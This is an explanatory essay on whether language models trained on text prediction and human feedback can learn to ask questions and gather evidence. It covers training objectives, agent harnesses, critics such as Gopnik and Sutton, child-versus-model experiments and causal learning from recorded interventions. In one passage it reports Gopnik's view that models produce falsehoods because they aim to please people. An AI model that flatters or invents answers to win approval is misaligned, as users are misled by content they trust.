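# Whether language models trained on text prediction and human feedback can learn to ask questions and gather evidence

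## How language models are trained, and what counts as asking a question

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so does newer software that writes code or searches the web with little supervision. These systems often produce questions, but that doesn't establish that they inquire. To inquire, here, is to ask a question or take an action in order to learn something not yet known. Some researchers argue that training on text prediction and human approval gives a model no reason to inquire, and so no way of learning to. To judge that argument, we need to know what each stage of training rewards and define "asking a question" precisely enough to test.

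### What training rewards

The first stage is next-token prediction. Developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Since the collection already contains the token that did follow, a program can score the prediction at once. For a text of T tokens the score, which researchers call the loss, is

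L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

Each term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, given the preceding tokens. Suppose the model has read "Why did the" and the text continues "bridge collapse?". The model gave "bridge" a probability of 1/8, then "collapse" 1/4, then the question mark 1/2. With logarithms to base 2, the terms are 3, 2 and 1 bits, so the loss on this fragment is 6 bits. If the model had given "bridge" a probability of 1/2, the loss would have been 4 bits. The training algorithm calculates which small change to each of the network's billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, would lower the loss. It makes those changes and moves on to more text. The resulting model is called a base model. Its predictions during training don't change the text it is trained on, including any explanation of the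 collapse that follows the question.

Newer methods have added to this stage without replacing it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. (Perplexity is the average loss restated as a number of choices. The fragment above averages 2 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as an even pick among four tokens.) Prediction is also improving faster than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), at the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. These figures cover only base models. In *Measuring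 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes that the loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, which produces much of what users see.

A base model is trained to predict the next token of text such as web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Its remedy was training on human feedback, which researchers had earlier tried on simulated robots and Atari games. The clearest early demonstration on language is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which models summarized Reddit posts.

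The method has three steps. People compare responses: Stiennon and colleagues' labelers looked at two summaries of a post and picked the better one, and the published dataset holds 64,832 such choices. Then a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the choices. It gives each response y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y), and training lowers the quantity

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

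where y_w is the response the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference between scores into a probability. If the preferred summary scores one point higher, the reward model has in effect predicted the labeler's choice with probability 0.73, and the loss is 0.31 in natural logarithms. With the scores the other way round it is 1.31. In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so the full reward was

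R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β is the strength of the penalty. People preferred summaries from the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion weights, to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Stiennon and colleagues say that the penalty encourages the model to explore. Here, exploring means that training keeps sampling varied summaries instead of settling on one. This helps the training algorithm identify what scores well, but the finished model has not necessarily learned to seek information itself.

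Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to requests of every kind, starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The contractors preferred answers from InstructGPT, a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights, to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the largest models, imitation and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computation spent on next-token prediction, based on figures in *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026).

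Each episode of InstructGPT's training consisted of one prompt and one response, and ended once the response was scored. A clarifying question (a question to the user about what the task is or requires) could therefore never receive a reply during training. The contractors also had instructions to infer what the user meant as best they could, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear.

In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the reward comes from an automatic check instead of a labeler's opinion. The model attempts a task, a program tests whether the final answer is correct or the code runs, and training makes the whole successful attempt more likely. Türkoğlu's example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was rewarded under fixed rules for the accuracy and format of its answers. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose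 from 15.6% to 77.9%. This stage can improve a model greatly even when the base model hardly changes. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss on text prediction but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. When an attempt has many steps, the reward at the end applies to all of them, including steps that only collected information.

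### Agents, weights and context

A model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to carry out such steps. An agent is a model run in a loop by this software, which is called the harness. *【Day 2】Agent 為什麼能一直持續運行？* ("Why can an agent keep running?"), a Chinese-language tutorial by the developer hardness1020 (2026), illustrates the loop with a user who asks for 23 times 19. The model writes a request for a multiplication tool with those two numbers. The harness runs the tool, adds the result, 437, to the record of the conversation, and calls the model again with the longer record. The loop stops when the model's output contains an answer and no further request. The same loop carries out an investigation when the multiplication is replaced with a web search, a program run or a message to the user.

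Real Python's *Build an AI Agent From Scratch in Python* builds a working agent in only about 90 lines of code. Even so, the harness considerably affects behaviour, because it controls which tools and text the model sees. Wright (2026), in *Your Agent Is Not the Model*, complains that people use "agent" and "model" interchangeably. Grootendorst (2026), in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, places the same model in four open-source harnesses and counts four completely different agents. An agent may therefore ask a good question because of the model's training or because of a line someone wrote into the harness.

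A second distinction, between weights and context, affects what "learning to ask" can mean. Training fixes the weights, while the context is the text the model can see as it works, including the user's request, earlier messages and tool results. Türkoğlu recounts an experiment in which a model answered questions about world leaders using a searchable copy of Wikipedia. With the 2016 copy, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. The answers changed when the experimenters swapped the copy, without retraining the part of the system that wrote them.

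A model learns to ask questions when training changes its weights so that it asks them at the right moments. It learns from an answer when the answer enters its context, and what it learned is lost when the task ends unless the harness saves a note or the developers later train on the record. A model with frozen weights could in principle be excellent at inquiry and retain nothing from it the next day. The argument that models cannot inquire is mostly about the weights, while much of the evidence on agents is about what they do with their context.

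### Four abilities

"Asking questions" covers at least four abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others.

The most modest of these abilities is wording a question, which means producing a sentence that a listener would understand as a question and could answer. Next-token prediction should teach this readily, because recorded text is full of questions. In the example above, the model lowered its loss by predicting a question mark. The ability is also easy to test by asking a model for ten questions about bridges and checking whether they make sense.

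Choosing an informative question for a given goal is harder. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, illustrate this with an animal guessing game. The player knows that the hidden animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. "Can it swim?" is a well-formed question, but it is useless because the player already knows the answer. The answer to "Does it have gills?" either identifies the shark or rules it out, and questions about eggs and feathers can then separate the other three. Useful questions differ from useless ones in their information gain, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty. In a game with known rules, a researcher can calculate this without judging the question's style. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) takes a similar approach with the game Battleship, comparing the questions that language models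 and people ask about the hidden ships.

A correct final answer is poor evidence that a model can gather information. Huang and colleagues found that on MediQ, an earlier medical test, a model with 30 billion weights answered about 60 to 70% of the cases correctly from the incomplete opening information, before asking anything. Their own test avoids this problem in two ways. Every problem appears once with each possible hidden answer, so guessing the most likely one does not help, and the main score measures whether the model collected enough information to determine the answer, regardless of what it then said.

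A model may be good at asking questions and still never ask one, because it doesn't notice on its own that information is missing. Users seldom say when they have left something out. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) tested this with mathematics problems that lacked a premise or a goal. The reasoning models of the time asked for the missing information in about 25% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in about 50% when it also told them to ask if necessary. When they did ask, their questions were mostly about what was missing.

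That seems to be a clean separation between noticing that information is missing and choosing the question that would supply it, and intuitive judgements would have missed it. However, the models asked less often on harder problems, so the questions they did ask may come disproportionately from problems where the missing information was obvious.

In one part of Huang and colleagues' study, the model is told to state how many facts a problem lacks. This is a reasonable measure of how well it judges the amount of missing information, but the instruction reveals that something is missing. A test of whether a model notices this on its own must leave out that hint. It must also mix complete problems with the incomplete ones, because otherwise a model that always asked for more information would get full marks.

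The last case is setting one's own question, where nobody has supplied the goal. *WildSEEK* (2026) cites the information scientist Gary Marchionini, who in 1995 defined information-seeking as a purposeful search for information. His definition does not specify whose purpose the search must serve. An agent that looks up the tensile strength of steel because a user wants a bridge design is serving the user's purpose. If the same agent noticed an odd pattern in the figures, unrelated to the design, and worked to explain it, the question would be its own in a much stronger sense.

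A prompt can supply part of a question. For example, "find something interesting to investigate" leaves the topic open but still tells the model to choose one. Good evidence that an agent has asked its own question would be a question that appears in neither the prompt nor the harness, that the agent gives up time or other resources to pursue, and that depends on what the agent already knows, so that different earlier findings would have led to a different question. Novelty alone isn't enough, because a program that joins random nouns into questions will also produce many that nobody has asked before.

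### Hard cases

All four definitions are about behaviour, which can be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a person bowing deeply, who may be showing respect, suffering from a stomach ache or looking for a lost contact lens. With questions, it usually helps to check whether the asker asks less when the answer is already available, and whether the asker acts differently depending on the reply.

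Many philosophers accept the rule that a person should inquire only if they do not know the answer. A teacher who asks a pupil, "When did Caesar cross the Rubicon?" already knows the answer. Gaszczyk (2023), in *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions*, treats exam questions as a separate kind of act, whose rule is that the asker has access to the answer and does not officially know whether the other person knows it. A game-show host with the answers on a card also fits this rule.

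The teacher can still be inquiring about the pupil. A well-chosen exam question separates pupils who have done the reading from those who have not, so the answer may be highly informative about the pupil, though not about Caesar. Sometimes the answer is not informative about the pupil either, as in Gaszczyk's example of a teacher who has heard the right answer in class and has to ask again in the exam to put it on record. A chatbot that quizzes a student should be judged the same way. Its questions show that it can word questions, but they are evidence of inquiry only if the next question depends on what the student got wrong.

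Knowing an answer doesn't always rule out inquiry either. People go back to check that they have locked the door, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who double-checks already knows. When an agent reruns a test, the practical issue is whether the result could still have been different and whether a different result would have changed what the agent did next.

Chatbots often end a response with "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" This is grammatically a question, but its use is closer to an offer. In a 2006 reply on the website AskPhilosophers, the philosopher Amy Kind points out that many sentences in question form do not function as questions. The chatbot's sentence could function as one, because the user's reply carries information about what the user wants. If the sentence appears after every response, even when the user has just said that they want no table, it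 is a habit of style. If it appears mainly when the user's wishes are unclear, and the model acts on the reply, it is a small inquiry. A single transcript is rarely enough to distinguish the two, but a few hundred in which the user's stated wishes vary probably would be.

When a fixed rule sends a search query, the system receives information, but the model may have played no part in requesting it. Many systems copy the user's words into a search engine before the model produces any tokens, whether or not the context already contains the answer. The person who wrote the rule, not the model, judged that information would often be missing. Rules can be more complex, such as searching only when a request mentions a recent date, and at some point it becomes reasonable to credit the whole agent system with noticing missing information, though it would still be wrong to credit the model. An experimenter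 can test whether the model itself notices missing information by removing the rule, leaving the search tool in place, and counting how often the model searches when it needs to and when it does not.

Willison (2026) quotes a late-2026 review by the developer Theo Browne, who had told GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours in, the model stopped and asked him which of two file names one of its own subordinate agents was writing video clips to. The question was clear, and an answer would have filled a gap the model had noticed, but Browne had no way of knowing the answer. Gaszczyk observes that people who inquire normally assume that the listener is competent to answer, and here that assumption was false. The value of a question therefore depends on who is asked and on what else the asker could do. Here the model could presumably have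 looked at the files. This is one user's anecdote about a pre-release version, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

A young child may ask "why?", hear an answer, and ask "why?" again. The wording is minimal, and the choice of question shows little skill, since the child asks the same thing about the sky, bedtime and the neighbour's dog. But nobody set the child the task, so if the child wants an explanation, the question is the child's own, even though the same child would be bad at choosing questions in Battleship. The child may instead be asking "why?" to keep a parent talking. Varying the reply could help distinguish the two motives. A child who wants an explanation should keep asking after "because it is" but stop, or ask something more specific, after a proper explanation, whereas a child who wants company should be equally content with either reply.

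Most people would add that the child is curious and feels that curiosity. Whether inquiry requires such a feeling is an open question, and some philosophers tie sincere asking to a state of mind in which the matter is still unsettled. The four abilities as defined here don't require any feeling, and a creature that felt curious but never acted on it wouldn't show them.

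## The argument that such models cannot inquire

Some of the researchers who doubt that language models can inquire study children. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher at Berkeley, works on how young children discover what causes what, and she and her colleagues Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy have given language models some of the same puzzles. Other doubters come from reinforcement learning, notably Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for founding work in that field, and from neuroscience, where Giovanni Pezzulo, Karl Friston and others study perception and action together. None of them sets out the whole argument. Assembled from their parts, it goes like this:

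1. Next-token prediction never rewards an act that changes which data arrive.
2. Training on human feedback rewards responses that please people at once, which favours answering over asking.
3. A model does not acquire an ability that its training never rewards. So a model trained in these two ways lacks the ability to inquire.
4. Tools give such a model access to new data, but people still do the inquiring. So models will inquire only if developers change the training or the architecture.

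### What prediction leaves out

Suppose a thousand stories in the training text describe someone opening a sealed envelope. The card inside is red in half of them and black in the rest, and nothing earlier in the story indicates which. The best a model can do is give each colour a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit per story. A person in the room could look at the card first and be certain. The model can't do anything like this in training, because it only outputs probabilities, and these don't change how the story continues.

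The formulas differ in the same way. The next-token loss, L, is a sum over tokens that stay the same whatever the weights are. With θ for the weights, reinforcement learning instead raises an expected reward,

J(θ) = E[R(a₁, o₁, …, a_n, o_n)]

where the model chooses each action a, and the environment returns an observation o that depends on it. If peeking makes the reward more likely, then a change in the weights that makes the model peek will raise J. It can't lower L, because L contains no actions.

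Sutton makes this point in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). Patel had proposed next-token prediction as a language model's goal. Sutton answered that it was not a goal, because a model has no effect on the tokens it predicts. He added that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will give it in response. This second claim goes slightly too far for a base model, because training text contains replies to questions and results of experiments, and the loss covers those tokens too. But the model never gets a reply to something it did itself, which is enough for premise 1.

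*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar contrast using active inference, a theory of how living things perceive and act. In this theory, an organism has a generative model that predicts its sensory input, and the organism acts partly to test and improve those predictions. In standard versions, the value of an action includes its expected information gain, so peeking into the envelope is worth 1 bit even if there is no prize for naming the colour. Pezzulo and colleagues call the models that generative AI learns "passive", because these models don't have to predict and control the effects of action. They also claim that intervening in the world is essential to genuine understanding, which is more than the argument requires.

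Active inference doesn't establish that language models cannot inquire. *Predictive Minds* (2023) applies the theory and concludes that language models fit it except in one respect: they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects. It also gives reasons why that loop may soon close. Gopnik has doubts about the theory, and calls Friston's account "very underspecified" in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (Cowen 2025). She agrees that learners look for surprises, but thinks that a theory changes at the next step, when the learner intervenes to reproduce or explain the surprise. The case for premise 1 therefore doesn't depend on active inference being right.

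In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) point out that it is also difficult for a model to determine when to look for evidence, because its output probabilities do not distinguish uncertainty that more data could remove from uncertainty due to chance. A model might give a probability of 1/2 both to "red" for a card already in an envelope and to "heads" for a coin that nobody has tossed yet, but peeking would help only with the card. The probability alone is indeed no guide here, though something else in the network might still distinguish the two cases.

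### What approval rewards

Gopnik comes closest to premise 2. She told Cowen that models produce falsehoods because their objective is to produce the sort of thing a human will like, whereas even a baby's objective is truth. This explains why a model might make something up, but to explain why it wouldn't ask, the argument also needs people comparing responses to prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question. That preference is plausible because InstructGPT's training episodes ended after one response, so a clarifying question could not lead to a better answer later. But only data on raters' choices can support the claim that they have it.

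Yiu and colleagues are more tentative about human feedback. They suggest that it may be another form of cultural transmission, and they complain that outsiders know very little about what feedback the models receive. They think it may simply remove the most obvious mistakes.

Sutton's main complaint applies less well to models trained on human feedback. He told Patel that a language model has no goal and that there is no "right thing to say", but a reward model's scores do define a right thing to say, even if poorly. A critic would have to argue instead that the trained model has the wrong goal, which is closer to Gopnik's view than to Sutton's.

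### From no reward to no ability

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which is false if taken literally. Training doesn't reward a base model for grammar as such, yet Yiu and colleagues find the syntax of these systems strikingly accurate. They conclude that patterns in text may be enough to teach many features of language. The model learns grammar because grammar helps it predict text. The premise must therefore mean that a model doesn't acquire an ability unless training rewards that ability directly or rewards something it helps the model do. It is not obvious whether inquiry is like grammar in this respect, since people who were inquiring wrote a good deal of the training text.

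Yiu and colleagues argue that inquiry is different because nothing in the training of language models is designed to seek truth in the way that perception or theory formation does. They describe the models as "cultural technologies", like writing, print and libraries, and as "imitation engines". Imitation, in their sense, passes on what others already know and allows some generalization. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder reaches a higher one. Innovation, by contrast, produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world.

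But an ability can appear without anyone designing for it, and Yiu and colleagues treat the question as one to settle by experiment. If a model trained only on language shows some ability, imitation is enough to produce it. If the model fails, the ability may require independent contact with the world. Their position is more cautious than premise 3, which rules out the first result in advance.

Gopnik has since put the cultural-technology view more forcefully. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) calls the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". When Cowen said that GPT-5 would beat him in an economics test, Gopnik asked him whether he or the Berkeley library knows more. The comparison explains how a system could store vast knowledge without seeking any. It doesn't show that language models are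 such systems, because a library can't solve new problems, and Cowen reported that the models usually solved problems he had just invented better than economists did.

### Children and models in 2023

Yiu and colleagues tested their view in two ways. The scores are out of date because newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, but the test designs still matter to the argument.

The tool test had two parts. In the imitation part, participants saw an ordinary tool, such as a compass for drawing circles, and chose which of three objects went best with it. In the innovation part, they had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. The stove was an irrelevant option.

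The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, who watched animations of each problem, and 30 adults. The models, which received the problems as text, were OpenAI's GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude, and Google's FLAN-T5 (XXL). Because the order of the options could change a model's answer, the researchers ran every problem in all six orders and averaged the scores.

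| Participant | Chose the object associated with the tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 (XXL) | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The most informative score is text-davinci-003's 8.9%. Random choice among three objects would give about 33%, so the model was not guessing. Association with the compass probably led it away from the teapot. GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 percentage points, which is only about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, calculated roughly from the published standard errors. This is weak evidence that the children were better. The earlier version of the article, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), did not include GPT-4 and called the models "much less capable"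 than people at this task. The published version, which has "less capable", does not establish whether GPT-4 owed its better score to training on images or to human feedback.

The tool test doesn't measure inquiry, because the participants couldn't ask questions or try out the teapot.

The second test came closer. It used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. The children had to find out which blocks were blickets and what kind of rule the machine followed (the "overhypothesis"). Some machines needed only one blicket, while others needed a combination. The rule affects what each trial shows. If the red block alone does nothing, it is not a blicket on a one-block machine, but it could still be one on a two-block machine. The machine and the word were unfamiliar so that participants couldn't recall the answer.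 Even four-year-olds experimented without being told how, and worked out which blocks were blickets.

The language models (ChatGPT, and Google's PaLM and LaMDA) could not experiment with the machine. The researchers described the children's trials to them in words, for example that the machine had lit up with the blue and red blocks on it, and then asked whether the red one was a blicket. The models did not arrive at the right overhypotheses, which suggests they were poor at drawing causal conclusions from a few observations. It is only weak evidence about whether they would have chosen good observations themselves, because the children had already chosen them. A test of inquiry has to let the model place the blocks. ARC-AGI-3, a later set of games with unexplained rules, gives the model this kind of control by letting it make the moves.

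Yiu and colleagues also reported that some models cited the laboratory's own earlier blicket articles as the source of their answers, so the task was not as new to them as the design required. They also found that two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which unlike the language models learn by acting, remained extremely limited compared with the children, even after training on every possible overhypothesis. This result counts against the view that the missing reward is the whole problem. Rewarding a system for the consequences of its actions may be necessary for inquiry, but it was not enough in this case.

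### Who inquires when a model has tools

Yiu stated the conclusion most bluntly in an interview, saying of ChatGPT, "It cannot go out there to make new observations" (quoted in Love, *Innovative three-year-olds expose the limits of AI chatbots*). This was true of a chatbot without tools, but perhaps only because nobody had connected it to anything. A harness that lets a model search the web or run a program removes that obstacle. The argument therefore needs premise 4, that people still do the inquiring when a model has tools.

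Gopnik's favourite folktale, *Stone Soup*, offers some support for this argument. The John Templeton Foundation reports that she retold it in a talk in early 2026. Travellers claim that they can make soup from stones, and the villagers gradually supply the carrots, onions and chicken. She argued that a language model similarly depends on the text that millions of people have written, and on the people who label data, refine prompts and give feedback. In July, Gopnik (2026) told the story again in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, along with stories of a golem and a digital child.

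People also contribute much to an agent's inquiry. The user supplies the problem, and the author of the harness decides which tools are available. A detective similarly receives a case from a superior and sends samples to a laboratory that other people built. Most people would still say that the detective is inquiring if the detective decides whom to interview and changes the plan after hearing the answers. Premise 4 is true of a system in which a fixed rule copies the user's words into a search engine, but it is doubtful when the model selects each search based on the last result. An experimenter could test whether the model does this by keeping the prompt and harness the same, altering an early result, and seeing whether the later searches change in a sensible way.

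Sutton's objection to such an agent would be about learning. He told Patel that language models are never surprised in any meaningful sense, because an unexpected event doesn't change them. Patel replied that a model working on a mathematics problem will notice that an approach is wrong and start again. Sutton seems to have been talking about the model's weights, which don't change when a test fails, and Patel about its context, where the failure is recorded and can change what the model does next. Sutton prefers a design that updates the weights during ordinary use, which would affect what the agent retains but not whether it had inquired.

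### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Language models cannot inquire" can mean at least three things, and the evidence that would refute one of them may leave the others untouched.

The boldest version of the argument is that a model trained only on text prediction and human feedback cannot, even in principle, learn to choose actions for the information they bring, however much training it gets. A single clear counterexample would refute this. A model with only those two kinds of training would have to choose more informative actions than a suitable control in an unfamiliar environment, and adjust them as results came in. The environment would need to be new enough that the model couldn't be repeating a recorded investigation.

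Few of the critics consistently hold this version of the argument. The full title of Yiu and colleagues' article ends with "Cannot (Yet)", and the article's conclusion is that machines "may need more" than language and images. Even Sutton, whom Patel introduces as thinking that language models are a dead end, softens his position slightly under questioning. When Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience, Sutton first objected that imitation gives no real starting knowledge, because without a goal there is no truth for the knowledge to be about. He later conceded that there is no reason why starting from human knowledge "has to be bad", but said it has turned out badly in practice because researchers get locked into it and lose to methods that scale better. That is a forecast about research strategy, and he has acted on it. According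 to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, in line with the remedy he proposed with David Silver. He now estimates that language models make up roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Pezzulo and colleagues also allow for some passive training. MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024) reprints their highlights, which suggest that future systems might learn through embodied engagement with the world "before – or instead of" passive training. If engagement beforehand would be enough, then passive training isn't harmful in itself, and their objection is that current models lack that earlier stage.

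A more modest version is that language models may be able to inquire, but without special prompting or further training they usually answer when they should ask. This is a claim about frequency, so a single transcript can't refute it. Refuting it would require showing that models, with no hint in the prompt, often ask or search on tasks that lack information and rarely do so on tasks that don't. The mathematics problems with missing premises support the modest version, at least for the models of 2025, which asked about twice as often when the prompt told them to ask if necessary. A one-sentence instruction can hardly have taught them how to ask, so they already had some ability that they weren't using.

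The remaining version of the argument is about motive: a language model might investigate very well when given a task and still have no reason to find anything out when nobody has given it one. Yiu and colleagues contrast the models with children, who are "curious, active, self-supervised, and intrinsically motivated". Sutton similarly thinks that part of an agent's reward should be for understanding its environment better. An agent that pursued a question of its own, which came from neither the prompt nor the harness, would be evidence against this version. Scores on assigned tasks are not evidence either way.

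It would be unfair to require that a model's motive for inquiry have no outside source. Children's curiosity presumably comes from evolution, but the questions they ask are still their own. If a developer rewarded a model for reducing its uncertainty, and the model then pursued questions of its own, the developer would have supplied the motive in much the same sense.

The three versions are easy to confuse in conversation. Gopnik told Cowen in October 2025 that she would be impressed by models that designed experiments and discovered something new about the world. Cowen replied that models already did this in biology. She turned to arithmetic without discussing his example, but later said that we would have to see what happened. A designed experiment would be strong evidence against the claim that models can't inquire, but it wouldn't show that they inquire without being asked. She set a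 stricter condition in the 2026 talk. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she would revise her view if a system explored the external world autonomously and changed what it thought as a result. An agent with an assigned problem might meet this condition if "autonomously" means only that the system chooses its own steps. If the system must also choose the problem, only the version about motive is still in dispute.

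### What "trained on" covers

The argument is about models trained only on text prediction and human feedback, as most leading language models were in 2023. Current leading models also go through reinforcement learning on outcomes, which can make them more likely to search if searching helped earlier attempts succeed. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow for these models, even though prediction still doesn't reward searching and human raters may still dislike questions.

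Gopnik resists this. When Cowen raised reasoning models, which owe much to this kind of training, she answered that they work like all the others, by finding patterns in the steps people took to solve problems and reproducing them elsewhere. That may well describe where many of the steps come from, but it leaves out that the later training makes successful attempts more likely, whether or not a person wrote down those steps. Her description fits a base model much better than a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which improved through training that used rules to check its answers.

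Sutton agreed with Patel that models solving mathematics problems are "in some way given that goal". But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because finding a proof means working out the consequences of assumptions, while learning about the empirical world requires seeing what happens. On this view, even a very hard proof is no evidence of inquiry into the world. The relevant cases are tasks in which the model can't calculate the answer from the information it has and must gather evidence.

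A defender of the argument can restrict it to models trained only on prediction and human feedback. The argument then applies to few of the leading systems in use. Its last step, that training must change, is also a much weaker criticism of those systems, because developers have already changed how they train them. People still disagree about whether rewarding outcomes is the right change, or whether, as Sutton believes, the agent must also keep updating its weights while it works.

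## Whether predicting recorded text can teach a model to experiment

According to premise 1, next-token prediction never rewards an action that changes what data the model receives. According to premise 3, a model doesn't acquire an ability that its training never rewards. Together, these premises imply that predicting text cannot teach a model to experiment. They are appealing partly because watching a system is usually not enough to find out what causes what.

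Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are each on half the time and are in the same state 90% of the time. X might switch Y, or Y might switch X. Either arrangement can produce the same record, with both lamps on 45% of the time, both off 45% of the time, and only one on for the remaining 10%. Someone who only watches the lamps could do so for years without finding out which arrangement is real, but someone who repeatedly turns X on by hand will soon know. If X switches Y, Y will be on in 90% of the trials. If Y switches X, Y will still be on in only 50% of them. Researchers call turning the lamp on by hand an intervention and write it do(X = on). P(Y on | do(X = on)) is 0.9 or 0.5 depending on the wiring, while P(Y on | X on) is 0.9 either way.

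The same problem arises with real data. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) describes a physician who sees that a drug, recovery and age are correlated. The drug may cause recovery, or age may influence both who takes the drug and who recovers. Several causal graphs (diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect) can fit the same observations.

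*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a sweeping conclusion that the computer scientist Judea Pearl drew from this in 2018. He wrote that a learning system can't get beyond association, whatever its objective, as long as it optimizes some property of the observed data with no reference to the world outside them. If that holds for language models, it is nearly enough on its own to show that predicting recorded text can't teach them to experiment.

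### Facts and strategies

Pearl's conclusion treats all recorded data as if it came from observation alone. But a model can passively receive data that people produced by intervening. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results in a scientific paper don't become observational just because we read the paper instead of writing it. Training text contains many reports of interventions, including those in articles and in programmers' accounts of debugging. A reader who finds the sentence "we turned X on by hand and Y came on" in one of them can work out how the lamps are wired without touching them.

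A model can learn causal facts by predicting recorded text. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), scientific text is full of claims about what happens when someone holds a variable fixed or changes it, and a model absorbs the regularities in those claims without running an experiment. The regularities reflect real causes because the writers understood those causes. Some critics accept this but still don't see it as an ability to investigate. Moritz Willig and others, whom Lampinen and colleagues cite, argue that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data".

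To work out how a new pair of lamps is wired, a model can apply a strategy, such as changing one thing, seeing what else changes, and using the result. Knowing how X and Y are wired won't help. Premise 3 has to be about strategies because the ability in question is inquiry. A strategy is also a pattern in text, though less obvious than a fact. It recurs across thousands of reports about unrelated things, much as grammar does, so it could in principle help a model predict what an investigator will do next.

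### Explore first, then use the result

Lampinen and colleagues explain how this could work. Suppose the recordings show an expert dealing with many systems, each with n variables and its own unknown causal graph. On every system the expert sets each variable in turn, watches the others, and then uses the results to reach a goal:

do(X₁ = x₁), do(X₂ = x₂), …, do(X_n = x_n), then the best actions for the goal

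The opening routine hardly varies, so a model that predicts the recordings well will reproduce it on a new system. Its context then contains enough information to determine the new graph. The model still has to predict what the expert would do given those results, but the context contains everything the expert used. The argument holds only if the graph is finite and has no loops, and if someone lets the model act after training.

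To test the argument, the researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on recordings of a programmed expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, linked by a newly drawn graph. The expert had five steps to set variables to 4 or −4, and was then told to make one named variable as large as possible. Training raised the probability that the network assigned to the expert's recorded actions, which is the same kind of objective as next-token prediction. The network's own actions played no part in training.

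D never affected E, even indirectly, in the 1,277 graph shapes used for training, although a shared cause could make the two rise and fall together. In the test graphs, D was the main influence on E. The trained agent ran its five experiments, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. A network that had learned only facts would have learned that D is useless for raising E. The agent's choices also matched the optimal ones significantly better than several shortcuts, such as repeating whichever earlier action had produced the highest value of the goal variable, or picking the variable most strongly correlated with it.

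The agents did much worse when the researchers had them watch instead of experiment, in both training and testing. They also generalized less well when training included only 428 graph shapes, and poorly when it included only 195.

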